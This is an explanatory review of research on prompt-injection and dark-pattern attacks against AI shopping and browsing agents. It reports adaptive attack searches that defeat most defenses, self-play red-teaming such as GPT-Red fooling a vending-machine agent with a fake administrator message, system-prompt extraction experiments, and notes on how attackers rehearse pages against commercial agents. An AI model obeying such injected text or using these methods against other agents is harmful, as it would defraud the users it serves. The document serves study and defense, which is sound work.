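Two of the twelve defenses guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. The other ten are relevant to injected instructions. The team tested eight of these on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent was tested. A language model wrote variants of the attack, a second model scored them from the agent's responses, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round, with up to 800 queries per case.

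The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against spotlighting, which Chrome's planner also uses, it rose from as little as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success without a defense and 14 with spotlighting.

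The attacks succeeded less often in two cases. PIGuard, a classifier, held the success rate to 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget would break that model too, but they didn't test this.

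The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix a plan before reading any untrusted content, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't compare skeptical models with structural controls, but the reason for the omission favors structural controls wherever they can be used.

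He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defenses and an undefended agent on two small open models. For each, they compared the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points, so the average increase across both models was 15.8 points.

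Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues measured fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on 40 cases from a subset they call vulnerable, because running everything would have cost too much. They explain the gap by pointing out that the defenses they tested judge whether a text looks like an attack, and an attacker can change how a text looks without changing its purpose. He and colleagues would rather have the model check whether its next action follows from the user's request.

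The obvious objection is that vendors can update their defenses, as OpenAI does with Atlas. A single update can fix many vulnerabilities. In the contest, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a vendor that trained against those attacks would have removed much of the danger.

But a vendor can patch only the attacks it learns about, and a user whose agent reports a successful errand has no reason to complain until the card statement arrives. A patch also comes too late for everyone whose agent has already read the page. The total loss depends on how many agents do so before the patch arrives, and nothing in the model limits that number.

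### What an attempt costs

The contest's $40,000 in prizes gives a rough price for attacks of about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per success. This counts only what the organizers paid, and most participants presumably worked for the hope of a prize. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of queries before an automated search first succeeded ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the cases in which it succeeded. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human competitors attempted, the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries, while at least one person broke each scenario.

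Criminals must set up a page and usually a domain for a live attack, and each public appearance gives a crawler, a browser's blocklist or a security firm a chance to detect it. None of these studies quantified that exposure. Laboratory attackers also knew more than most criminals would. Contestants could read the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

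The attacker can avoid much of the exposure by rehearsing in private. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial browsing agent, point it at an unlisted address and revise the page until the agent gives in. Only the finished version has to go live. And if the instruction on page A sits in a customer review, no blocklist is going to include the honest shop that published it. (The attacker still needs a site to receive the card details.)

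Rehearsing does leave traces with the vendor, who can close an account that keeps feeding its agent hostile pages. Practicing on a downloaded open-weight model leaves none, but it prepares the attacker poorly. None of the attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. So the objection is a serious one for the best closed models, because attackers don't have the unlimited attempts that the premise suggested. Whether the limit protects anyone depends on how many attempts it allows, and in the DeepMind tests 150 were enough against most models.

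### Hardening by self-play

Even if cheap attempts defeat a weak detector, a strong one might require so many attempts that the attack loses money. An attacker profits on average if p × G is greater than c, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. A fake shop that takes $89 can spend up to about 45 cents per attempt when p is 0.5%, but only 8 cents when p is 0.09%, roughly the rate implied by Gemini 4 Argon's first 150 attempts.

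OpenAI has made the most ambitious effort to lower p. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which two opponents learn by competing. In each round, the training system picks a task, a defending model and one place where outside text enters, such as a single search result. GPT-Red writes a text for that place, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything an outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender takes the forbidden action, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The training system then updates both models.

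OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow kind of attack. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, and fewer than 4% of the new attacks GPT-Red wrote for the contest's scenarios succeeded. On harder tests, with attacks and kinds of task kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Label errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests, and OpenAI's other safeguards were off. Even so, Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

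Smaller models have improved too. He et al. trained a defender to reason about whether an action serves the user's task, using a simulated attacker that earned extra reward for varied attacks. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on all 40 cases, those averages would correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials per model.

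Hardening does lower p, but it provides no bound, for two reasons. The first is that attackers can reuse an attack, which spreads the effort of a long search over every agent that later reads the page.

The other reason is that a measured p depends on the attacker used to measure it. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on the Gemini Flash models, but in only 87 when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who saw only the Flash results might have thought the defense was perfect. GPT-5.6's rate below 4% calls for similar caution, because it was measured with the same attacker whose attacks had trained GPT-5.6. An attacker with a different style might do better or worse. Kurakin and colleagues found that models that are good at exploiting software flaws also tend to be better at this kind of attack, so a released model's measured resistance can fall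 as other models improve.

The argument also doesn't need to assume that every learned detector must have an error attackers can reach. Nobody has proved that, and a future detector might not have one. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment can at best fail to break a defense, which doesn't prove the defense sound. So even if nobody has broken a detector yet, its user still doesn't know the most they can lose.

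### One success, and what people do

People also click on false links and buy from fake shops, but we don't conclude that human judgment is worthless as a protection. A single failure therefore doesn't seem enough to dismiss an agent's judgment either.

The comparison is fair, but it supports limits for both people and agents. A careful person with a credit card also relies on the card's limit and the bank's power to refuse a charge. The agent is also easier to attack than a person in two respects. An attacker can show a model the same checkout 320 times, and the model starts each session with no memory of the earlier ones, while a person would grow suspicious. One model also serves many users, so whatever fools it for one shopper may fool it for others. None of the adaptive-attack studies tested people on the same attacks, so they can't show whether an agent errs more or less often than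 its user would.

If the agent errs less often than the shopper, delegating the purchase lowers the average loss even without a limit on losses. A shopper who can absorb a lost $89 may reasonably care only about the average. The same reasoning would be reckless for an agent with access to the user's savings, where one successful attack could cost more than years of avoided small losses.

At OpenAI's office, a minimum price limited how much an attacker could achieve against a working AI-run vending machine. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against the machine, which takes messages over Slack. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real system: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. It aimed for $0.50 because that was the lowest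 price the machine allowed. Wallace and colleagues don't specify what enforces that minimum. If ordinary code does, the limit on price cuts held even after the model had been fooled.

### A filter in ordinary code

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense in ordinary code against the same kind of attack. The researchers placed three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions. An attacking model then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and carrying the best attempts forward. Four defenses that relied on telling the model what to trust or protect all failed, between rounds 49 and 277. A filter on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a classifier, failed at round 39. The only configurations that never leaked were the two with an output filter, code that blocks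 any reply containing text from the standing instructions.

Moving a check outside the model isn't enough, because the input filter is also partly code. The input filter had to recognize unlimited ways of asking for the secrets, while the output filter only had to find a few known strings. A card limit has the same advantage as the output filter, because the issuer only compares two numbers.

However, the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues counted a leak when the reply contained the secrets or other text from the instructions. The filter blocks almost exactly the same text, so it and the scoring rule would nearly always agree. A paraphrased or encoded secret would have passed the filter and gone uncounted, as they acknowledge. The number of attacks is also unclear, since they report 15,000 in the final test, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Several of the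 seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

The study also has a result that supports relying on the model's judgment. When the team removed the output filter and combined all the other defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30. So no attack extracted a secret, although each of these defenses had failed when used alone. Five thousand attempts don't rule out a successful attack, but they show that several layers of fallible judgment can work much better than one.

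### From injected instructions to false claims

These experiments all measure whether an attacker can make a model carry out an instruction, as on page A, so the argument needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to the false claim on page B.

Most of the premises also hold for fake shops. The owner can rewrite the page at any time and test it on a commercial agent first. An incoming order shows that the attack worked as clearly as any laboratory score. One completed purchase costs the user $89, and possibly more if the shop keeps the card number.

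The premise about errors changes when the attack uses deceptive claims instead of injected instructions. For injected instructions, a simple rule would always be right, at least in principle, which is that text on a web page has no authority to command the agent. Self-play teaches the defender to act on that rule, and the harmless goals in the DeepMind test measure how well a model follows it. No such rule exists for claims, because the agent has to believe some of them to shop at all.

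A fake shop can also copy the brand's own page word for word. A detector that reads only the page must then give both shops the same verdict, either accepting the fake or rejecting the genuine one, so the fraudster doesn't need to adapt to it. The argument against relying on the page alone is therefore stronger for false claims than for injected instructions.

An agent can also check a page against facts from outside it. The owner of a fake shop can rewrite the page a hundred times without changing the brand's real web address. In Zscaler's test with the imitation DeBank site, no model was fooled once it could compare the site with the genuine one. An adaptive attacker would have to manipulate the outside source instead, for instance by planting recommendations where the agent looks for them. That may take longer and leave more traces, but the adaptive-attack studies did not measure it. Their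 success rates, whether 0.5% or 34%, also don't predict how often an agent would believe a false claim.

These studies do hint that the two kinds of deception overlap more in practice than their definitions imply. Nasr and colleagues note that successful attacks commonly presented the harmful action as a step that the user's own task required. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker did this better than the others. The message that fooled the vending machine falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. In each case the injected instruction worked partly because the model accepted a false claim, which suggests that automated search could also find persuasive false claims if directed to do so.

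Self-play training against such claims would be harder to set up. A program can check whether an agent made a forbidden payment, but to reward the right amount of doubt, the trainer has to know which shops are real and penalize the agent both for trusting fake shops and for rejecting real ones.

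## Whether more capable models are deceived less often

Training a model to doubt false claims is harder than training it to refuse injected instructions, but it may be less necessary. A more capable model reads pages more accurately, reasons for longer and knows more about how shops work, so it might see through many tricks without special training. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) concluded that more capable agents are easier to manipulate, while *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found that agents resist manipulation better as models improve.

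Most experiments on this question use dark patterns, like the pre-ticked $11.99 membership on page C. To avoid buying the membership, the agent must be able to notice the ticked box, understand that the user doesn't want a membership and that clearing the box removes the charge, and clear it before placing the order. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities buys the membership, so a test that records only the final order can't show which one was missing. An agent that can't reach the checkout also avoids the membership, although it may lack all three abilities.

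### DECEPTICON

Cuvin and colleagues built 700 web tasks, each with one dark pattern that a careful visitor can avoid. Of these, 600 run on websites that language models generated for the test and 100 on saved copies of real pages. The patterns fall into six groups:

- Sneaking adds costs or items the user didn't choose, as on page C.
- Urgency relies on countdowns and scarcity messages.
- Misdirection steers the choice with confusing wording or prominent buttons.
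- Social proof cites the behavior of other customers, which the site may have invented.
- Obstruction puts extra steps in the way of what the user wants.
- Forced action presents an unwanted step as if it were required.

An agent receives a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and has 15 steps to reach it. Cuvin and colleagues recorded whether it reached the goal, even with unwanted extras, and whether it triggered the dark pattern, even if the task failed, so a run can meet both criteria. Each agent tried each task ten times. The researchers also recruited 200 people to do the same tasks without telling them about the dark patterns.

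| Who did the tasks | Triggered the pattern (generated sites) | Triggered the pattern (real pages) | Reached the goal (generated sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI o3, low reasoning effort | 59.6% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
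| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 81.0% |

Each agent reached the goal in at least 98.7% of runs on versions of the generated sites without the dark pattern. The tasks were therefore easy, and the dark patterns caused the failures.

Cuvin and colleagues summarize their results as dark patterns succeeding in over 70% of tasks for agents, compared with 31% for people. Four of the six agents exceeded 70% on the generated sites, but only GPT-4o did on the real pages. Even so, agents fell for the patterns about twice as often as people did.

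The size of the gap between people and agents depends on the kind of pattern. Social proof worked on 17.7% of people and on 60% to 94% of agents. Obstruction worked on 44% of people and on at least 86% of agents. The gap nearly disappears with sneaking, the pattern on page C. It worked on 54.5% of people, 50.0% of o3's runs and 62.5% to 86.2% of the other agents' runs. People often miss the box on page C too, so a user who delegates that page to an agent isn't giving up a reliable safeguard.

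### The inverse-scaling claim

Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of one open model, Qwen-2.5 VL. Dark patterns worked on 38.5% of the smallest model's runs (3 billion parameters) and 73.7% of the largest's (72 billion). They also varied how many reasoning tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use, which is roughly how much text it may write to itself before acting. Dark patterns worked on 37.6% of runs with 256 tokens and 71.2% with 16,384. For o3, more reasoning effort made no difference. They call the pattern an inverse scaling law, meaning that models become more vulnerable as they become more capable.

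However, the small model rarely got anything done. The last column of the next table is 100% minus both recorded rates. Because some runs count under both, this is the minimum share of runs in which the agent neither reached the goal nor triggered the pattern.

| Model | Reached the goal | Triggered the pattern | Did neither (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 38.5% | 49.8% |
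| Qwen-2.5 VL, 72 billion parameters | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 37.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 reasoning tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |

In about half of its runs, the small Qwen model neither completed the user's task nor triggered a dark pattern. Counting those runs as resistance makes it look careful. The small model triggered 3.3 patterns per completed task and the large one 1.9, so the large model did better by this rougher measure. For Flash, the number rose only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6. Results for the small models on the sites without dark patterns would help distinguish caution from lack of ability, but the study's main text gives none.

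Two other results from the study also fit poorly with the claim. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5 triggered fewer patterns on the generated sites than the older GPT-4o, and o3 reached the goal most often while triggering the fewest patterns.

Still, a transcript from Flash suggests one way more reasoning could hurt. The model had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy a particular one before it sold out. With 256 reasoning tokens, Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose a different product. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought it. One transcript doesn't establish a general pattern, but a weak model would be unlikely to make this mistake.

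Cuvin and colleagues describe three common kinds of failure in the agents' reasoning. In the first, the agent doesn't notice the deceptive pattern. For example, it never mentions a donation that the site added to the cart. In the second, the agent reads the content but doesn't recognize the trick. Offered two air fryers at $882.90, an agent chose the one with a higher crossed-out price because it looked like better value. In the third, which they call erroneous reasoning, the agent notices the trick but still gets the answer wrong. One agent recognized a privacy question as a deceptive double negative, but worked through the negatives incorrectly and agreed to share the user's data.

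They expect defenses to help most with ignoring and trusting, and say that erroneous reasoning will decrease only as models become more capable. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more capable agents are more vulnerable.

### Agents that fail before they meet the trick

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, looked more closely at agents that fail without falling for a trick. They built four websites (a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal) and tested six agents in 88 scenarios, each containing one dark pattern. Every agent ran on GPT-4o and tried each scenario three times. On average the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time, with rates ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E and 14.9% for WebArena to 69.3% for Browser Use and 72.3% for Skyvern.

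Browser Use and Skyvern were also among the best at completing tasks when there was no dark pattern, with success rates above 70%. WebArena's was about 31%. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which a weaker agent failed its task without falling for the trick. The agents rarely avoided the trick deliberately, and in most recordings they got stuck on an obstacle or failed before reaching the page where the trick would have mattered.

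Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, found the same in a test with annotated screenshots of real and generated pages. Their weakest agents clicked deceptive elements in only 2% to 4% of tasks. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, completed 9.5% of tasks and in nearly all the others clicked on parts of the page that did nothing. UI-TARS, a stronger agent, completed 43.5% of tasks and was deceived in 23.5%.

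Clumsiness doesn't explain all the differences between agents in the 88 scenarios, though. Ersoy and colleagues also report how often each agent completed the task while falling for the trick, so we can compare the agents on completed tasks alone. Skyvern fell for the trick in about 72% of the tasks it completed, and Agent-E in about 28%. Agent-E can't have avoided the tricks in these tasks by getting stuck, because it finished them. It may have completed only the easier scenarios, or its software may present pages in a way that hides some tricks.

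A sixfold difference between agents that all run on GPT-4o can't be due to the model's capability. Cuvin and colleagues concluded from their own results that vulnerability depends mainly on the model rather than the surrounding software, but the agents they compared often differed in both.

Ersoy and colleagues also tested three of the agents with different models while keeping the software fixed. Without dark patterns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed between 65% and 69% of tasks. With one dark pattern, they fell for it 53.8%, 51.3% and 65.8% of the time, respectively. Models that were about equally good at the tasks thus differed by up to 14.5 percentage points in how often they were deceived.

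### Why SusBench found agents and people about equal

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, used code to insert dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel, food and media sites as the pages loaded, and gave 313 tasks to five agents. Twenty-nine people each did between 10 and 20 of the tasks, and most never suspected that the researchers had added anything. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5, avoided them 68.3% of the time. The other four agents scored between 62.4% and 66.0%, and a statistical test detected no overall difference between people and agents.

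People fell for similar shares of the patterns in the two studies, 31.0% on DECEPTICON's generated sites and 32.5% in SusBench. The results for agents differ much more, with GPT-5 falling for 70.8% in DECEPTICON and 31.7% in SusBench. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap.

Guo and colleagues excluded runs in which an agent never responded to the pattern, but these were only 6.4% to 12.8% of each agent's tasks, too few to explain the gap. The mix of patterns probably matters more. SusBench includes several patterns that almost no one falls for, such as a refusal button with guilt-inducing text or a large, colorful button for the option the site prefers.

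The two studies disagree most clearly about social proof, which both tested. In SusBench agents avoided it more than 92% of the time, while in DECEPTICON it worked on at least 60% of every agent's runs. The results probably differ because of what the social proof was recommending. The example in SusBench promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, next to a button for declining, so an agent can refuse without judging whether the popularity is real. DECEPTICON describes social proof that biases a choice the agent has to make anyway, such as which product is best. Popularity is relevant evidence for that choice, so the agent needs to doubt the claim itself. The unwanted membership on page C differs from the "official outlet" on page B in the same way.

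The software around a model also affects how often it is deceived. Guo and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, which gives the model a screenshot and a list of page elements, and in Anthropic's computer-use tool, which gives it only the screenshot. With Browser Use, the model avoided 93.1% of pop-up ads but only 46.7% of ads disguised as normal buttons. With the screenshot alone, it avoided 65.5% of the pop-ups and 83.9% of the disguised ads. The element list makes a faint close button easy to find, but when Browser Use marked the fake button, it left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

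SusBench reports worse results for page C. Agents avoided pre-ticked options in only 13.3% to 36.7% of cases, and people in 44.1%. Both did worse with hidden information, such as an extra fee that appears only after a click. People found it 17.6% of the time and agents 8.3% to 14.7%.

The match between people and agents is also less certain than the averages suggest. The 29 participants were young and well educated, and all shopped online at least weekly. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated consumers fell for dark patterns more often. Finding no difference in a sample this small doesn't prove there is none.

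### Newer models

The models tested in DECEPTICON, SusBench and the 88 scenarios all date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. Three 2026 benchmarks tested newer models.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) ran WebDecept, the oldest of the three, on five models, including GPT-5.1 from November 2025. WebDecept measures failures only among runs that reached the trick, so an agent that gets stuck early doesn't look safe. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners, but it consistently missed links that secretly led to a different page or domain and checkout totals that didn't match the item prices. It still missed both tricks in a variant of the test where its instructions told it not to click links leading off the site, to check the total against the items before paying, and to stop if they didn't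 match.

The instructions told GPT-5.1 what to do, but it apparently didn't use that knowledge. The secret link is also the closest any of these benchmarks comes to page B, since the agent can end up on a site other than the one it meant to visit. None of the benchmarks tests an agent on a shop that lies about who owns it.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested 13 agents on 140 pairs of tasks. In each task, the agent reads a chart on a dashboard and then submits a decision on a form, such as which region should get priority. The two tasks in a pair are identical except that one chart is honest and the other is misleading, although a careful reader can still work out the right answer. The misleading charts lowered the agents' average success rate by more than 34 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped from 80.0% to 37.1%.

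Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved with the honest chart, it failed 55.4% with the misleading one, and in 50.0% it chose the wrong option that the chart suggested. Inability to do the tasks can't explain these failures, because the agent had already solved them. Its score also dropped more than the average across agents, although a model with a higher starting score has more room to fall. A chart with a distorted scale isn't strictly a false claim, since its numbers may all be accurate, but as on page B, the agent draws a wrong conclusion from what the page shows.

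### CAVEAT and the case for capability

The best evidence that capability helps comes from CAVEAT. Its nine simulated marketplaces include a general store, a food delivery service and a site for short-term rentals. The agent gets a request such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements, and exactly one product in the catalog is best. In the steered version, the marketplace uses eight common commercial techniques:

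- sponsored placement
- rankings that favor the platform's preferred products
- fees that appear late
- discounts and reference prices
- pre-selected add-ons
- scarcity messages
- ratings and badges
- extra effort for some choices

None of these techniques misstates a fact that matters for the decision. The control version has the same products and prices but doesn't use the techniques.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, had the smallest drop, from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general store at low effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product under steering, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. At high effort, Sol's rate rose to 90.0%.

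The last result is the most informative about capability because changing the reasoning effort doesn't retrain the model, whereas differences between generations could come from training unrelated to general ability. Sol resisted steering much better with more reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 also improved, from 11.7% to about 50%, but medium effort helped it as much as high.

This seems to contradict the Gemini Flash result, in which more reasoning made dark patterns more effective. Part of the explanation is the way each study counts agents that get stuck:

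| Study | What it counts | How a stuck agent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Runs in which the pattern worked | As having resisted |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Runs in which the pattern worked | As having resisted |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Tasks with a deceptive click | As having resisted |
| Guo and colleagues | Patterns avoided | Not counted if it never responded to the pattern |
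| Shi and colleagues, WebDecept | Unsafe actions after the trick appeared | Not counted if it never reached the trick |
| Li and colleagues, charts | Failures on tasks solved with an honest chart | As a failure, if it had solved the honest version |
| Li and colleagues, CAVEAT | Purchases of the best product | As a failure |

Scoring a stuck agent as having resisted makes weak models look safer than they are. CAVEAT has the opposite bias, so some of the older models' zeros may reflect incompetence rather than deception. Comparing each model with the control partly corrects for this, and Sol still does best on that comparison. The Flash result may also contain a real effect, as the air fryer transcript suggests, but DECEPTICON's scoring can't show how large it is.

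CAVEAT also shows where reasoning stops helping. In a harder version, the store has 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. At high effort, Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering. In each of those 50, it stopped on the first results page and bought a product that met the requirements. It never looked at the best product, so reasoning about the ones it had seen could not have helped.

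The harm in that case is modest. The user gets a suitable product and probably overpays or settles for a slightly worse one, whereas following page A's instruction would give away the card details. CAVEAT's scoring may also miss the harm from page C. It counts a run as optimal when the agent buys the right product, so buying the right shoe along with an unwanted membership would apparently pass.

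When Li and colleagues tried the eight techniques one at a time in the general store, sponsored placement lowered Sol's rate at low effort the most, from 100% to 63.3%. A preferred ranking lowered it to 75.0% and late fees to 83.3%. The other five each lowered it by 10 points or less. In another experiment, they moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot. When the product was in its normal position, the agent looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48, so the prominent position changed the agent's judgment of a product it had usually noticed anyway.

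Agents also misread what the user wanted. When a request named two equally important preferences, Sol usually treated the first as more important. In 45 of 50 runs, it chose the product that best met the first preference among those it had inspected. When the order was reversed, it chose the inspected product that best met the other preference in 41 of 50 runs. An agent that gets the user's priorities wrong can't know which of a shop's suggestions to resist.

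### Resistance to injection is not resistance to deception

The best newer models resisted most attacks in the public contest and in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests. But those attacks were injected instructions, like the attacker's command on page A, so the results don't show whether a model would believe a false claim or overlook a ticked box.

GPT-5.6 models resist most injected instructions, yet one of them, Sol, never found the best product in CAVEAT's harder store. Knowing whose instructions to follow doesn't help a model judge a ranking or a misleading chart, so a good score on injection tests is weak evidence that the same model will handle page B or page C well.

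### Capability, training or the software around the model

Several experiments gave agents one of the three abilities from outside and measured how much that helped. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions and told it to avoid them. This reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12% across four agents. They also tested a guardrail, a separate model that checks each page and identifies the suspicious element for the agent. It reduced effectiveness by an average of 28.6%, and the agents reached their goal in 58.3% of runs, up from 23.4% without a defense.

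The four agents originally fell for an average of 74.7% of the patterns. It isn't clear whether those reductions are percentage points or proportions, so with the guardrail they still fell for somewhere between 46% and 53%. A guardrail can miss a trick too, which matters for designs that use one model to check another. But the reasoning transcripts suggest that noticing the patterns was no longer the main problem. Some agents acknowledged the pattern and went ahead anyway because they thought the step was necessary. Patterns that take several steps to get around stayed effective even after the guardrail had pointed them out. Agents with a guardrail did worse on misdirection than those with only the added instructions.

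Ersoy and colleagues told agents which trick a page contained and how to avoid it. Agents still fell for it 43.0% of the time, 31.8% below the rate without a warning. They tested only two scenarios, with three runs per agent and prompt. But since the agents had been told about the trick and how to avoid it, most of the remaining errors must have been failures to act on the warning.

CAVEAT changes the agent's procedure instead. Its software has the model list the user's requirements before browsing and keeps that list fixed. It also gives the agent a tool to check, before buying, whether it has searched enough and settled the important facts. In the harder store, Sol's rate rose from 0% to 80.0%. The checking tool alone raised it to 66.7%, the list alone to 6.7%, and similar advice in the instructions, without the list or the tool, to only 13.3%. This is still model-level skepticism, because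 the agent can skip the tool and the model judges its own evidence. The modified software also takes 2.6 times as long as the standard software.

Model capability still limits what better software can achieve. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, bought the best product in 4.2% of runs with the same procedure. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 22.9% on tasks it had not been trained on.

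Training can also target deception more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to check each click before it happens. They penalized it ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for rejecting a legitimate one. With this checker, UI-TARS clicked deceptive elements in 1.5% of tasks instead of 23.5%, and it completed 58.0% of tasks instead of 43.5%. A smaller checker eliminated deceptive clicks, but the agent then completed only 35.5% of its tasks, fewer than without a checker. Their setup is hard to judge because they state a limit of three steps per task but report averages of more than 25 steps for some agents.

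Neither capability nor targeted training alone explains the differences between agents. The claim that capability makes agents more vulnerable rests largely on weak models that got stuck before a trick could work. More capable models resist steering better when they can get the facts they need, as Sol's gain from longer reasoning shows, but they still followed misleading charts and overlooked inflated totals. Targeted training accounts for much of the better resistance to injected instructions, at least in GPT-5.6. The software around the model can matter as much as upgrading the model by a generation, because it determines what the model sees and whether it checks its work before buying.

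All of these rates also come from pages that did not change in response to the agent, so they could be worse against a shop that revises its pages until agents give in. Guo and colleagues point out that designers keep inventing new patterns, and that it is unclear whether an agent trained on one set will recognize the next.

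## Assume-compromise design in browsers and operating systems

Browsing agents still follow some injected instructions and believe some false claims, and nobody can tell in advance which pages will fool them. Browser and operating system engineers have long faced a similar problem, because large programs contain mistakes that an attacker may find first. One of their answers is assume-compromise design, which limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over one part of a system. Readers can judge such a design by asking which part its designers assume is lost and which protections still work without it.

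### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for multi-user computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). No one knew how to build a system without flaws, so they hoped the principles would make flaws fewer and less serious.

The principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should have only the privileges they need for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the staff at the gate may print the full passenger list. Someone who steals the clerk's password can cancel the booking of any passenger whose name he knows, but can't print the list. Designers who apply the principle assume that any one user or program may fail, and they limit the damage to what that user or program had permission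 to touch.

Another of the principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this because the two kinds of list fail differently. If an allowlist leaves out a genuine shoe shop, the user soon notices that the agent can't buy there. If a blocklist leaves out a fake shop, the purchase goes through, and the user may not notice until the shoes fail to arrive.

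### The sandboxed renderer

In 2008, most browsers ran as a single program, usually with all the user's privileges. An attacker who exploited a bug in the code for displaying images could read the user's files or install software. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, described how Google's new browser divided the work.

The renderer is the part of the browser that interprets the HTML, runs the page's scripts and decodes its images. This work is complicated and handles untrusted content, so attackers are most likely to find an exploitable bug there. A separate part, the browser process, keeps the cookies and saved passwords, connects to the network and displays the address bar. The renderer runs in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks almost every attempt to open a file or other protected resource. For anything more, the renderer must ask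 the browser process, which checks the request.

Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew an unpatched flaw and could run any code in the renderer. They also assumed that the attacker owned a web address not yet on any blocklist. The address, a security certificate and a server together cost about $5. In an earlier study, they attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

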